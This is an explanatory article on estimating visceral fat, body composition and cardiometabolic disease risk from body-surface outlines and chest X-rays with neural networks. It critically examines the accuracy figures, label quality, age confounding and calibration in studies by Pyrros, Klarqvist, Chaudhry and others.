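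Larger studies also found that simple measurements work fairly well. Pouliot and colleagues studied 81 men and 70 women in *Waist circumference and abdominal sagittal diameter* (1994) and concluded that waist size and depth were the best simple guides to visceral fat. In *Abdominal fat depots measured with computed tomography* (1988), age and BMI together explained 68% of the variation in visceral fat area among men and 74% among women. Adding waist size explained another 8 percentage points for men and nothing more for women. A model that uses the whole outline has to improve on these results to justify the extra work.

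These groups included both thin and heavy people, and it is easy to predict that a heavy person has more visceral fat than a thin one. In *Sagittal diameter in comparison with single slice CT*, Schoen, Thaete and colleagues (1998) tried the harder task of comparing people of similar size. They measured visceral fat in 40 patients, using an average of 42 CT slices each. Abdominal depth explained 50% of the variation in visceral fat across the whole group, but only 20% among patients with a BMI of 27 or more. Among patients whose depths were within 2 centimetres of each other, visceral fat varied almost threefold.

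Depth was a worse measure of visceral fat in the heavier patients, explaining 20% of the variation compared with 50% in the whole group. R² often falls when a group is more uniform, but one CT slice through the lower back explained 87% of the variation in both groups, so the heavier patients still differed a great deal in visceral fat. With only about 20 heavier patients, the exact figure of 20% is uncertain.

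### Why similar outlines can hide different amounts

Depth includes everything between the front and the back of the body: muscle, spine, organs and both kinds of fat. A full set of slices gives the network more information, but the network still can't measure any of these layers separately. The two people with circular 100-centimetre waists but different layers of subcutaneous fat would have identical measurements in that slice, despite the large difference in their visceral fat. The network could tell them apart only if their bodies also differed at other heights.

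If people with a lot of subcutaneous fat always had a lot of visceral fat too, this would hardly matter. The figures in Chaudhry and colleagues make it possible to check. At the third lumbar vertebra, the standard deviation is 104.6 square centimetres for visceral fat, 111.2 for subcutaneous fat and 177.0 for the total. The variance of a total is the sum of the two variances plus twice their covariance, so

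177.0² = 104.6² + 111.2² + 2 × covariance.

The covariance is about 4,011. Dividing it by 104.6 × 111.2 gives a correlation of 0.34, and squaring that gives 0.12, so one kind of fat explains only about 12% of the variation in the other. The correlation would probably be higher among men or women alone, since men tend to have more visceral fat and women more subcutaneous fat. Still, the ratio of visceral to subcutaneous fat in this dataset ranges from 0 to 4.46, with an average of 0.73, so patients clearly store fat very differently.

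The network can also use indirect clues, such as signs of age. One of Chaudhry's networks estimated patients' ages from pictures of the abdominal surface with an average error of 6.2 years, and older people tend to have more visceral fat than younger people with the same waist size. Such clues make predictions more accurate on average but can make them less accurate for people who are unusual for their age.

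A large abdomen may contain little fat, because gas, fluid, pregnancy, an enlarged organ or weak abdominal muscles can also push the front outward. *Visceral Fat assessment from 3D body mesh*, from ShapeScale, a company that sells a 3D body scanner, compares the company's estimates with DXA. Its operators excluded people with a strongly protruding abdomen but very little visceral fat as "implausible cases". Such people exist, and they are the most likely to get a false alarm from a shape-based test, so leaving them out makes the test look more accurate than it would be in ordinary use.

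### Silhouettes of 40,032 people

The best evidence on how much can be learned from a full outline comes from *Silhouette images enable estimation of body fat distribution and associated cardiometabolic risk* (Klarqvist, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022). The researchers took whole-body MRI scans of 40,032 UK Biobank participants and reduced each one to two black-and-white silhouettes, one from the front and one from the side. They then trained a neural network to predict, from the silhouettes, the fat volumes that other software had measured on the original scans. They trained several versions so that each participant's prediction came from networks that had not been trained on that person's data.

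The front silhouette shows the body's width at every height, and the side silhouette shows its depth. The network therefore had two of the three measurements Pyrros named, but for the whole body instead of just the abdomen. It explained 88.5% of the variation in visceral fat and 93.4% in abdominal subcutaneous fat.

Part of the 88.5% comes from the difference between men and women, who averaged 5.0 and 2.6 litres of visceral fat. Within each sex, the figure was about 85% for men and 83% for women. Klarqvist and colleagues also built a model from age, weight, height, BMI, waist and hip size and the body's electrical resistance, which many bathroom scales use to estimate fat. It reached 72% for men and 73% for women. Silhouettes are clearly better, though the simple measurements already account for most of the variation in visceral fat.

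The ratio of visceral to abdominal subcutaneous fat is much harder to predict, because a person's overall size hardly helps. Its correlation with BMI was only 0.14 in men and 0.22 in women. The model with all the simple measurements explained just 17% of the variation in men and 26% in women, while silhouettes explained 55% and 50%. So the outline contains a lot of information that weight and tape measurements don't capture. But about half of the variation in the ratio remained unexplained, even with data from 40,032 people.

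Two participants were the same sex and matched on age, BMI and waist size, but one had 9.2 litres of visceral fat and 4.5 litres of abdominal subcutaneous fat, while the other had 3.7 and 9.3 litres. A doctor relying on BMI and waist size would have put them in the same risk group.

The predicted ratio was also associated with disease. Among overweight men, 9.5% of those with a normal waist and a predicted ratio in the top fifth had type 2 diabetes, compared with 3.7% of those with a large waist and a ratio in the bottom fifth.

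The ratio predicted from silhouettes was more strongly associated with existing diabetes than the ratio measured by MRI. After adjustment for BMI and waist size, each standard deviation of the predicted ratio multiplied the odds of diabetes by 1.70 in men and 1.74 in women, compared with 1.43 and 1.50 for the measured ratio. The prediction can't be more accurate than the measurement it was trained on, so the network was probably picking up other features of body shape that go with diabetes, such as thin legs or little fat around the hips. If so, a model trained on the abdomen alone would miss some of them.

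Fewer participants developed a disease after the scan. Over a median of 2.8 years, doctors recorded 235 new cases of type 2 diabetes and 607 of coronary artery disease. Each standard deviation increase in the predicted ratio was associated with a 33% higher rate of new diabetes in men and a 51% higher rate in women, again after adjustment for BMI and waist size. These percentages are rough because there were so few cases, but they are in the same direction as the results for existing disease.

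Klarqvist and colleagues made their silhouettes from MRI scans, and Pyrros's team made its meshes from CT scans, so neither study tested a camera. Other groups have tried DXA outlines and photographs. For example, *Prediction of total and regional body composition from 3D body shape* fitted 3D meshes to DXA silhouettes.

Researchers had estimated visceral fat from an outline before 2026. Pyrros's team extended the idea to muscle, bone, liver and arteries, trained the network to predict 13 diseases directly, and tested it on scans from another institution.

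### Predicting the whole interior

Computer-vision researchers have tried the more ambitious task of predicting where each tissue lies. *3D Surface-to-Structure Translation with Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) describes an early system that cut a 3D surface into slices and used a network trained on CT images to fill in each one. Its developers already suggested that a surface scan might one day indicate what disease a person is likely to have. The system also produced human-like internal structures for the Stanford Armadillo, a cartoonish monster that graphics researchers use as a test object. Because a network can fill any outline with anatomy that looks convincing, the only useful test is to compare its output with the real interior.

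*HIT* (Keller, Arora and colleagues, 2024) fits a standard adjustable model of the human body to each person's surface and uses MRI scans to train a network that predicts which tissue lies at any point inside the body. A body lying in a scanner is squashed where it touches the table, so *HIT* includes a step to reverse this compression. Pyrros's CT meshes are also squashed at the back.

Visceral fat is the tissue of most interest for disease risk. Keller's team labelled it, together with fat inside the muscles, as a separate tissue in the MRI scans, but the abstract of *HIT* lists only subcutaneous fat, lean tissue and long bones as the tissues the network locates.

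More recent work predicts the shape and position of individual organs from a depth image, a picture in which each pixel records the distance to the camera. *Internal Organ Localization Using Depth Images* (Kats, 2025) covered 11 structures and found that even 100 training examples were enough to capture some of the differences between people. *Depth to Anatomy* (Kats, Geissler and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 41 organs and bones, using 10,020 MRI scans from the German National Cohort. Its network uses a single view of the front of the body. The aim is to help staff position patients in a scanner. Preparing a patient, including positioning, takes an average of 5.7 minutes.

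The predicted surfaces were an average of 7.7 millimetres from the real ones, which is accurate enough for moving a scanner table. But the average Dice score, which measures how much the predicted and real shapes overlap, was only 0.44. Software that uses images of the inside of the body can score above 0.9 for muscle and fat. The outline reveals roughly where an organ is but not its exact boundaries.

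A network can estimate an organ's volume well even if its Dice score is low. Suppose it predicts a cube-shaped organ 5 centimetres wide at the right size but 2.5 centimetres too far to the left. Half of the predicted cube overlaps with the real one, so the Dice score is 0.5, but the volume is exactly right. Pyrros's network has the easier task, because it only has to estimate the amount of visceral fat without outlining it.

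## How the network is trained on CT and used without it

Pyrros's network uses the 165 numbers that describe the skin to estimate the 10 CT biomarkers and the probability of each of the 13 diseases. The team has not published the network's layout or settings, but most multi-task networks follow the same general approach.

### One network with 23 outputs

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its first layer multiplies each of the 165 measurements by a parameter, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. It does this many times with different parameters, which produces a list of numbers for the next layer. In a multi-task network, all the tasks share the early layers. Each task then has its own small final layer, called a head, which converts the numbers from the shared layers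 into a prediction, such as litres of visceral fat or the probability of heart failure.

The parameters start out random, so the first results are useless. Training compares the results with the right answers and adjusts the parameters to reduce a single number, the loss. The standard loss for one patient is

L = Σ wₖ (yₖ − ŷₖ)² − Σ vⱼ [dⱼ ln pⱼ + (1 − dⱼ) ln(1 − pⱼ)].

The first sum covers the 10 biomarkers, where yₖ is the CT measurement and ŷₖ the network's estimate. The second covers the 13 diseases, where dⱼ is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and pⱼ is the predicted probability. The factors wₖ and vⱼ set how much each task counts.

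The first part of the loss is squared error, which penalizes one error of 2 litres as much as four errors of 1 litre. The second is cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If a patient has heart failure and the network predicts an 80% risk, the penalty is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. The penalty rises to 1.61 for a prediction of 20% and 4.61 for a prediction of 1%.

The size of a squared error depends on the biomarker's units. In the dataset of Chaudhry and colleagues, liver volume has a standard deviation of 433 cubic centimetres and muscle density one of 16.4 HU. An error of half a standard deviation is equally serious for both, but its square is about 47,000 for liver volume and 67 for muscle density. Training on these unscaled errors would improve the liver volume estimates and do little for muscle density. To prevent this, developers usually divide each biomarker by its standard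 deviation before training.

Rare outcomes cause another imbalance. Only 11.4% of the patients in that dataset died during follow-up, so a network could keep its loss fairly low by predicting a small risk for everyone. Chaudhry and colleagues gave rare outcomes more weight and also trained on batches with about as many positive as negative cases. Each of these corrections multiplies the predicted odds of death by about 88.6 / 11.4, or 7.8, which turns a real risk of 5% into a prediction of 29%. Together they would turn the same 5% into 76%. This may be why the best cut-offs for predicting death were 0.8 or 0.9.

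Inflating every risk this way doesn't affect the AUROC. But if Pyrros's team used similar corrections, they would have to rescale the 13 probabilities before anyone could read them as real risks.

### When joint training helps and when it hurts

Joint training helps most when the tasks depend on similar features and some tasks have few examples. In Chaudhry's dataset, about 1,800 of the 23,506 scans (7.8%) are from patients with chronic liver disease, while almost all have a visceral fat measurement. A network trained only on liver disease would have to learn which parts of the outline are relevant from those 1,800 cases. If it is also trained to estimate fat, its shared layers can learn from nearly every scan. Sharing layers also makes it harder for the network to memorize the quirks of a few patients, because the same layers have to work for every task.

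The tasks can also interfere with each other. A change to the shared layers that improves the estimate of visceral fat may worsen the estimate of bone density. Researchers call this negative transfer. It is more likely when the tasks have little in common or when one contributes much more to the loss than the others.

Chaudhry and colleagues tried joint training on ten tasks and got poor results. The table compares the AUROCs, as percentages, of ResNet-18 networks trained separately on each task with those of a ResNet-18 trained on all ten at once.

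| Task | Trained separately | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Death during follow-up | 83.9% | 61.5% |
| Heavy calcification of the aorta | 84.3% | 62.5% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 73.5% | 58.4% |
| Age (average error) | 6.5 years | 14.5 years |

Predicting the average age for everyone would have given an average error of 13.2 years, and the joint network did worse than that. Conflict between the tasks can't easily explain this, since a network that ignored the outline could still have learned to output the average. Poor training settings are a more likely cause. The team reused the settings from the separate networks and acknowledges that they may not suit joint training.

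In *Opportunistic detection of type 2 diabetes using deep learning* (2023), Pyrros, Borstelmann and colleagues had already used joint training successfully, training one network on chest X-rays to predict six groups of diseases together with age, BMI and two other quantities. The new body-shape network also seems to have avoided the collapse, since Hall reports an AUROC of 80.1% for mortality. It is still unclear whether 23 separate networks would have done better.

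### Where the right answers come from

Pyrros calls the method "cross-modality" because it uses one kind of measurement to train a model that works from another. The CT measurements serve as the correct answers during training. After training, the parameters stay fixed and the formula needs only the 165 numbers, which any device that can capture the same outline could in principle supply.

Other researchers have used ultrasound in this way to train models that analyze heart tracings, and Zhou and colleagues used DXA to train PhotoScan. This approach is useful because it requires the expensive measurements only for training and testing. Pyrros's team could also use scans already taken for other reasons, so nobody received extra radiation for the study.

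The outline and the answers match exactly because they come from the same scan. If the team had paired a phone scan with a CT scan taken two months later, some patients would have gained or lost weight in between. The disadvantage is that the network has learned only from outlines made by CT scanners.

CT provides the target values for the 10 biomarkers, but it can't show directly whether a patient has high blood pressure or will die within a few years. Chaudhry and colleagues took their diagnoses from medical records, and Pyrros's team probably did the same. Because records contain errors, someone with undiagnosed diabetes counts as healthy during training, even though a screening test should find such people. The claim of "CT-level" information therefore applies more to the biomarkers than to the disease risks.

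### What the outline can't determine

Suppose three people have exactly the same outline but have 2, 3 and 7 litres of visceral fat. Their 165 numbers are identical, so the network has to give all three the same estimate. If it estimates 4 litres, their average, the squared errors are 4, 1 and 9, which add up to 14. An estimate of 3 or 5 litres would give a total of 17. Under squared error, the best estimate is the average among people with the same outline.

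In practice no two outlines are identical, but the network still has to learn from people with similar outlines, so much the same problem arises.

If Y is the amount of visceral fat and X is the outline, statisticians write this average as E[Y | X]. The total variance then splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)].

The total variance is the variance between the averages for different outlines plus the variance among people with the same outline. A network given only the outline can explain at most the first part, so the highest possible R² is the first part divided by the total.

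Here is an example with six people and two outlines:

| Outline | Actual visceral fat (litres) | Best estimate (litres) |
|---|---|---|
| Slim | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| Large | 3, 6, 9 | 6 |

The total variance, 7.33, is the sum of the variance of the best estimates, 4, and the average variance within each outline, 3.33. The highest possible R² is therefore 4 / 7.33, or 55%. Two of the six people have 3 litres of visceral fat, but the slim one gets an estimate of 2 litres and the large one gets 6. The person with 9 litres also gets 6. A larger network or a million more scans wouldn't fix these errors. An extra measurement, such as a blood test, could help if it differed between people with the same outline.

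The estimates also vary less than the real values, because the network estimates unusual people to be closer to the average than they are. With the best possible estimates, the size of this effect depends on R². For example, patients in Chaudhry's dataset with a visceral fat area of 347 square centimetres are 200 above average. Their estimates would typically be about 327 (180 above average) if R² were 90%, but only about 207 (60 above average) if it were 30%.

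Even an R² of 90% leaves sizeable errors for individuals. The standard deviation of visceral fat area in this dataset is 104.6 square centimetres, and the standard deviation of the errors would be √0.1 times that, or about 33. If the errors followed a bell curve and had the same spread for everyone, a person with an estimate of 100 square centimetres, the usual threshold for excess visceral fat, could easily have an actual area anywhere from 35 to 165. The errors are probably smaller for lean people and larger for heavy ones. Such estimates could still be useful for comparing groups or deciding who should have a better test, but they can't replace a CT measurement.

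The people most affected are those with much more or less visceral fat than their body outline suggests. A slim person with a lot of visceral fat would gain the most from a test that measures more than body size, but a shape-based model is likely to underestimate it.

Disease probabilities have the same limit. If 20 out of 100 people with the same outline have heart failure, cross-entropy is lowest when the network predicts 20% for all 100. That risk is correct for the group, but it doesn't show which 20 people are ill.

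### Age and sex in the outline

The network receives neither age nor sex, but it can infer a good deal about both. Guessing the average age for every patient would give a mean squared error of 265. Chaudhry and colleagues' best network had an error of 64 using only pictures of the abdominal surface, so R² was 1 − 64/265, or 76%. The average error was smaller for men (5.8 years) than for women (6.6 years).

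Pyrros and colleagues did not test whether a network can identify a patient's sex. It probably can in most cases, because men and women tend to differ in waist and hip shape and in where they store fat. They mention earlier research in which image networks easily learned patients' self-reported race and other sensitive characteristics, so a network may still use such information even when it is left out of the inputs.

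One of Chaudhry's networks detected heavy calcification of the aorta with an AUROC of 84.8%, although calcium in an artery deep inside the abdomen shouldn't change the skin. This is probably because older people have more calcium and differently shaped abdomens. In *AI model predicts disease risk from just the body shape*, Pyrros says that age predicts arterial calcium and bone density better than body shape does. If so, it would be simpler for patients to enter their age than for a network to estimate it from their shape and then use it to predict calcium.

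The same problem affects predictions of death, heart failure and other conditions that become more common with age. A high AUROC from "shape alone" doesn't show how much shape adds to age and sex. To find out, researchers have to compare a model that uses age and sex with one that also uses shape.

Hall reports a score of 89.3% for predicting visceral fat from body shape and 55% for predicting it from demographic information. If shape were only a stand-in for demographics, it couldn't score higher than they do, so it must contain a lot of extra information about visceral fat. This comparison doesn't show how much shape adds to the prediction of each disease.

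Doctors who use such a model would also have to avoid counting age twice. Suppose it predicts a 15% risk of heart failure for a 70-year-old whose abdomen looks typical for that age. The 15% already reflects part of the effect of age, so a doctor who raised it because the patient is 70 would probably overestimate the risk. It would be better to retrain the model with age and sex as additional inputs.

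### Detecting diabetes from chest X-rays

Pyrros's chest X-ray study is an earlier attempt to find disease with a cheap and common image. The team collected 271,065 X-rays taken of 160,244 patients at Duly Health and Care between 2010 and 2021. The training was multi-task, but mostly not cross-modality because the labels came mainly from diagnosis codes. The loss combined cross-entropy for the diseases with squared error for quantities such as age and BMI.

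The team then tested the network on 9,943 other patients who had X-rays in the first seven months of 2022. Its AUROC for type 2 diabetes was 84%, compared with 79% for a statistical model that used age, sex, BMI, race or ethnicity, language and neighbourhood deprivation. Of the patients the network marked as high risk, 1,381 had neither a diabetes diagnosis nor a recorded HbA1c test, which measures average blood sugar over the previous few months.

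Its advantage was larger among people aged 35 to 70 with a BMI below 25, where the AUROC was 89% compared with 77%. US guidelines recommend diabetes screening for adults of that age only if they are overweight or obese, so a test that works in slimmer people could find cases that doctors miss. Only 79 people in this group had diabetes, so these figures are less certain.

To find out which parts of the image influenced the predictions, Pyrros and colleagues covered small squares of the X-ray one at a time and measured how the result changed. The most important areas included the centre of the chest, the upper abdomen and the lower neck, where fat can build up. The network had apparently learned something about where patients store fat, although nobody had given it fat measurements.

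It was much worse at estimating blood sugar itself. In 15,945 patients with an HbA1c result from within 30 days of the X-ray, the predictions followed the line

predicted HbA1c = 0.105 × actual HbA1c + 5.497,

with an R² of 15%. Doctors diagnose diabetes at 6.5% or above. On average, the network predicted about 6.1% for patients with a healthy value of 5.5% and about 6.5% for patients with a very high value of 10%. This is a severe case of the pull towards the average. The same network could rank patients by their chance of having diabetes fairly well, so a good AUROC for a disease doesn't mean that a model can measure the quantity that defines it.

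### Later tests on other patients

The AUROC fell to 77% when the team tested the network on 5,026 X-rays from Emory University. Three years later, *Prediction of Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus From Chest X-Rays* (Lagari, Farooq and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger outside test on 39,908 patients at an academic medical center in Chicago. Pyrros was again a co-author. Of these patients, 53% were Black and 23% Latino, whereas about 75% of the original patients were white. The table gives the AUROCs for diabetes that patients already had and for new cases within three years.

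| Information used | Existing diabetes | New diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| BMI | 60.9% | 56.0% |
| Age, sex, race and neighbourhood deprivation | 74.4% | 66.4% |
| The same plus BMI | 76.6% | 67.7% |
| Chest X-ray alone | 79.2% | 69.5% |
| X-ray, BMI and demographics | 80.8% | 70.3% |

Pyrros's body-shape model needs this kind of comparison. Demographics and BMI reach 76.6% without the X-ray, and the X-ray alone reaches 79.2%. Adding the X-ray to demographics and BMI raises their 76.6% by only 4.2 percentage points. The comparison is slightly unfair to the X-ray network, because the team fitted the models without X-rays to patients from this center but used the network unchanged.

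For new diabetes, the X-ray added just 2.6 points, possibly because the network learned from patients who had already been ill for some time. Diabetes and its treatment can change the body, so these patients may show different signs from people who are about to develop the disease. Most of the diagnoses that Chaudhry and colleagues tried to predict were also already present at the time of the scan. If the same is true of Pyrros's body-shape study, its AUROCs probably overstate how well the model would predict future disease.

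Lagari and colleagues also checked whether the predicted risks matched the real ones. They calculated a calibration slope, which is 1 when the risks are correctly spread out and above 1 when the model underestimates risk in high-risk patients. The slope was about 1 for white patients, 0.94 for Black patients, 1.08 for Latino patients and 1.26 for Asian patients. The AUROC was highest for Asian patients, at 87%, so the network ranked them well by risk. But it underestimated the risk for those at highest risk, so a single cut-off could miss more of the Asian patients who have diabetes.

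### Estimating body composition from chest X-rays

*XComposition* (Alipour, Gratzl and colleagues, 2025) is a closer parallel to the body-shape model. It describes a multi-task network that was trained using CT measurements but works from a chest X-ray and the age, sex, height and weight in the patient's health record. The study included 1,118 patients from 30 US health systems who had a chest X-ray and an abdominal CT scan within three months of each other. TotalSegmentator labelled the tissues on CT, and 215 patients formed the final test group. The table shows the correlation between the network's predictions and the CT measurements, where 1 is perfect.

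| CT measurement | X-ray only | Health record only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcutaneous fat volume | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Visceral fat volume | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Muscle volume | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Bone density | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Aortic calcification | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

Adding the X-ray improved the estimates of fat but not of muscle volume. The four facts alone gave better estimates of aortic calcification, which fits Pyrros's remark about age.

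RSNA's *AI Tool Extracts Body Composition Data from Routine Chest X-Rays* describes the agreement with CT as strong, but a correlation looks higher than the R² for the same predictions. A correlation of 0.76 corresponds to an R² of at most 58% (0.76²), well below the 88.5% that Klarqvist and colleagues got for visceral fat from whole-body silhouettes. XComposition had only 726 patients for training, and a chest X-ray shows little of the abdomen, so the difference doesn't prove that silhouettes are the better input in general.

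Alipour and colleagues give the average error for visceral fat as 667 cubic centimetres per metre of height squared, but they probably meant plain cubic centimetres. With an error as large as the one stated, the model would do no better than guessing the average for every patient, which doesn't fit with a correlation of 0.76. In plain cubic centimetres, the error would be about a quarter of the average volume of 2.8 litres.

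Bad images caused some of the largest errors. One X-ray left out parts of the body that the network relied on, and the network estimated 0.66 litres of visceral fat for a patient who had 4.2. Nicholas Stucky, a senior author, told RSNA that before doctors use the tool, researchers need to show that it improves decisions or patients' health.

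## How accurate the predictions were

Pyrros's team developed the network using 23,479 scans of 18,701 patients and tested it on 24,913 scans from Stanford. Interpreting the results requires knowing who these patients were and what counted as a disease in their records.

### The two groups of patients

Phelan reports that 57% of the development patients were women. In Chaudhry and colleagues' dataset the share is 56.8%, another sign that the two collections are almost the same. That dataset contains every abdominal CT scan available from one private healthcare company between August 2003 and September 2021. Nobody selected the patients by age, sex, race or health, and Chaudhry's team warns that this may have introduced demographic biases.

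Chaudhry and colleagues used 70% of the patients for training, 20% for choosing settings and 10% for the final test. Some patients had several scans, so the team kept all of each patient's scans in the same group. Otherwise, a network can score well by recognizing a body it saw in training. Pyrros's team presumably did the same for any tests on its own scans, but has not described how it split them.

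The Stanford scans come from Merlin, a dataset that shares its name with an AI model for interpreting abdominal CT scans. Akshay Chaudhari, who wrote the back pain study, leads the Merlin team, according to *Machine learning analysis of CT scans* from the US National Institutes of Health. In *Merlin*, Blankemeier, Kumar and colleagues (2024) report collecting 25,528 consecutive scans of 18,321 patients between December 2012 and October 2018. Of these patients, 37% were staying in the hospital, 35% came from emergency services, 16% were outpatients and 8% were under observation.

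The public version has 25,494 scans of 18,317 patients, according to Hugging Face's *Merlin Plus*. That page lists all the scans as coming from the emergency department, but the original paper's breakdown is more detailed and probably right. Pyrros's team used 581 fewer scans than the public version contains and has not explained why. If the team excluded scans that cut off the sides of the body, the test left out some of the largest patients.

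About 97% of the Merlin scans were taken shortly after an injection of contrast dye, which raises the measured density of the liver and, to a lesser extent, bone. Many of the development scans probably had dye too, since the average liver density in Chaudhry's dataset is high, at 82 HU. If dye was more common at Stanford, the network could underestimate liver and bone density there even if it had learned the right relationship.

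Merlin's patients were mostly ill enough to be in a hospital, so the test tells researchers little about healthy people.

### Existing disease or future disease

The announcement uses "risk" to cover both detection and prediction. A model can only detect heart failure that a patient already has at the time of the scan, and it predicts the disease only if the diagnosis comes later.

*AI model predicts disease risk from just the body shape* describes the 13 outcomes only as "cardiometabolic, renal, hepatic, bone and mortality outcomes". The coverage lists seven: visceral obesity, death, heart failure, kidney disease, high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes and osteoporosis. Visceral obesity may be a cut-off applied to a biomarker rather than one of the 13. Chaudhry's list of diagnoses includes all five diseases, plus heart attack, cardiovascular disease, impaired glucose tolerance and chronic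 liver disease. Those four are good candidates for the unnamed outcomes.

Death is the only outcome Chaudhry's networks predicted that comes after the scan. Even that label is imperfect, because it covers deaths "during follow-up" and patients scanned in 2003 had far more time to die than those scanned in 2021. A healthy patient scanned early may therefore be counted as a death, while a sicker patient scanned later is counted as a survivor.

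Merlin has two kinds of disease label. For the first, Blankemeier and colleagues took the ICD codes (standard diagnosis codes) that the hospital assigned during the visit when the patient was scanned. They grouped 16,553 codes into 1,692 broader conditions. These labels cover what a patient had at the visit or earlier, so they can't show whether a model predicts new disease.

The second kind does concern future disease. For six chronic diseases, Blankemeier and colleagues sorted patients by when the first diagnosis appeared. A patient scanned in 2015 and first diagnosed with diabetes in 2018 counts as a new case. A patient with at least five years of later records and no diagnosis in that time counts as healthy. They excluded patients who already had the disease and those who had no diagnosis but less than five years of later records.

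The Merlin model, which uses the whole CT scan, had an average AUROC of 81.2% for 692 conditions recorded at the visit and 75.7% for new cases of the six chronic diseases within five years. The comparison is rough, because the diseases differ and the team had only 69 to 136 positive examples of each chronic disease for training. Still, a model that uses only the skin would probably also do worse on future disease than on existing disease.

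Pyrros's team has not said when the diagnoses in its study were made. Most of them were probably existing ones, as in Chaudhry's dataset.

### How well shape predicted fat

Hall reports these scores for the three fat biomarkers:

| Biomarker | Body shape alone | Demographics alone |
|---|---|---|
| Total fat | 95.3% | 25.7% |
| Subcutaneous fat | 92.9% | 29.9% |
| Visceral fat | 89.3% | 55% |

Hall does not name the statistic, which could be R² or a correlation. It can't be the AUROC, because an AUROC of 25.7% would be far worse than guessing. If 89.3% is R², the errors in visceral fat area would have a standard deviation of about 34 square centimetres in a population like Chaudhry's. If it is a correlation, R² is 80% (0.893²) and the standard deviation would be about 47 square centimetres.

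There is some evidence that Pyrros's scores are R² and some that they are correlations. The scores for visceral and subcutaneous fat are very close to the R² that Klarqvist and colleagues got from whole-body silhouettes. But the scores for demographics look too high to be R². Among Pooler and colleagues' patients, sex accounts for only about 6% of the variation in subcutaneous fat, so age and any other demographics would have to explain another 24 percentage points to reach 29.9%. If 29.9% is a correlation, the R² is only 9%, which is much more plausible.

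The figures therefore seem a little more likely to be correlations, which would mean that shape explains about 80% of the variation in visceral fat and demographics about 30%. Under either interpretation, shape predicts visceral fat far better than demographics do.

The demographics almost certainly do not include BMI, because heavy people usually have more fat and a model given BMI would score well above 25.7% for total fat. The table shows that shape predicts better than facts such as age and sex, but not how much better it predicts than measurements taken with a scale and a tape measure. That gap is probably much smaller, since simple measurements already explained most of the variation in visceral fat in Klarqvist's study.

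Total fat was the easiest of the three to predict and visceral fat the hardest, as one would expect if the outline shows the amount of fat more clearly than its location. The scores can be used to check this, assuming the fat volumes vary in roughly the same way as the areas in Chaudhry's dataset. If the scores are correlations, the error variance would be about 2,200 for visceral fat and 1,700 for subcutaneous fat. If the two errors were unrelated, the error variance for total fat would be the sum of these, 3,900. The score for total fat implies only about 2,900, so the errors must partly cancel out. When the network underestimates visceral fat, it tends to overestimate subcutaneous fat. The pattern is the same if the scores are R² values.

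Errors in opposite directions are a problem for the ratio of visceral to subcutaneous fat, because they add up in a ratio. Neither Hall nor RSNA gives a score for the ratio, or for muscle, liver, bone density or calcification.

### How well shape predicted disease

Hall gives five AUROCs for shape alone. The last column shows what each label most likely means, judging by Chaudhry's dataset.

| Outcome | AUROC | Likely meaning of a positive label |
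|---|---|---|
| Visceral obesity | 95.1% | High visceral fat on the same scan |
| Osteoporosis | 83.6% | Existing diagnosis |
| Death | 80.1% | Death after the scan |
| Heart failure | 79.9% | Existing diagnosis |
| Type 2 diabetes | 72% | Existing diagnosis |

RSNA adds that the model performed well for kidney disease and high blood pressure, but gives no figures.

The model scored highest, at 95.1%, on visceral obesity, the outcome closest to body shape. Visceral obesity is a yes-or-no version of the visceral fat measurement, so this score is further evidence that the network can estimate fat, but not that it can tell whether a patient is ill.

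It is not entirely clear that all five scores come from Stanford. Hall ties the visceral obesity score to the 24,913 external scans and lists the other four in the next sentence, without saying which scans they came from. The team could identify visceral obesity from the scans alone, but the other four outcomes require medical records. Chaudhry and colleagues wrote that Merlin lacks the diagnosis codes their own tasks needed.

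The imaging company PYCAD says the public release includes the five-year disease labels, which cover diabetes and osteoporosis but not heart failure or death. If Pyrros's team used these labels, its scores for diabetes and osteoporosis would measure how well the model predicted future disease. The team may also have had access to fuller records, since Chaudhry works at Stanford. Until the team publishes the details, visceral obesity is the only outcome in the table with a clear external result.

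Chaudhry's picture-based networks reached 83.9% for death and 74.2% for type 2 diabetes on patients from the same company as the training data. Pyrros's scores are a few points lower, which would be a small and normal drop if the new scores come from another hospital. If they don't, the 165 measurements may contain less information than the pictures.

Diabetes has the lowest score, and poor labels may be part of the reason. In Chaudhry's dataset, 44.6% of patients are labeled as having type 2 diabetes, which is very high for people with an average age of 55. Under a second set of codes in the same dataset, 13.0% have diabetes without complications and 8.3% have it with chronic complications, for a total of at most 21.3%. The two sets of codes agree much more closely on heart failure, at 11.4% and 9.9%.

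Even a good model will score lower if some patients labelled as diabetic don't have the disease. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 80% when every label is right. If one in five patients labelled as diabetic is healthy, the model ranks that patient above another healthy person only half the time, so the measured AUROC falls to 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50%, or 74%. Chaudhry's best network scored 80.1% for diabetes with chronic complications, about 6 points more than for type 2 diabetes in general. More accurate labels could explain the gap, but so could a more distinctive body shape in people with advanced diabetes.

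### Why osteoporosis scored so well

Osteoporosis, a disease of low bone density, has the second-highest score in the table, although Pyrros considers bone density hard to predict from body shape.

One explanation is that a yes-or-no label is easier to predict than an exact density, so the network could estimate density poorly and still rank most patients correctly. In Chaudhry's dataset, 14.7% of patients have osteoporosis. If these were the patients with the lowest bone density, and densities and estimates followed a bell curve, an AUROC of 83.6% would require a correlation of only about 0.65 between estimated and actual density. The R² would then be about 42%, leaving more than half of the variation in density unexplained.

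Age is the most likely source of even a correlation of 0.65. If everyone lost about 2.1 HU of bone density a year throughout adult life, midway between the rates for Pooler's middle-aged men and women, the spread of ages in Chaudhry's dataset (a standard deviation of 16.5 years) would create a standard deviation of about 35 HU in bone density. The actual standard deviation is about 54 HU. Age would therefore explain 35²/54², or 42%, of the variation, the same share that a correlation of 0.65 explains.

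The network has to infer age from the outline. If it does so as well as Chaudhry's best network, the same calculation gives an AUROC of about 79% for osteoporosis. Sex and body size could account for the gap between 79% and 83.6%, because osteoporosis is more common in women and in thin people. These figures are rough because bone loss is less steady than the calculation assumes, but they show that the network could score close to 83.6% from age, sex and size alone.

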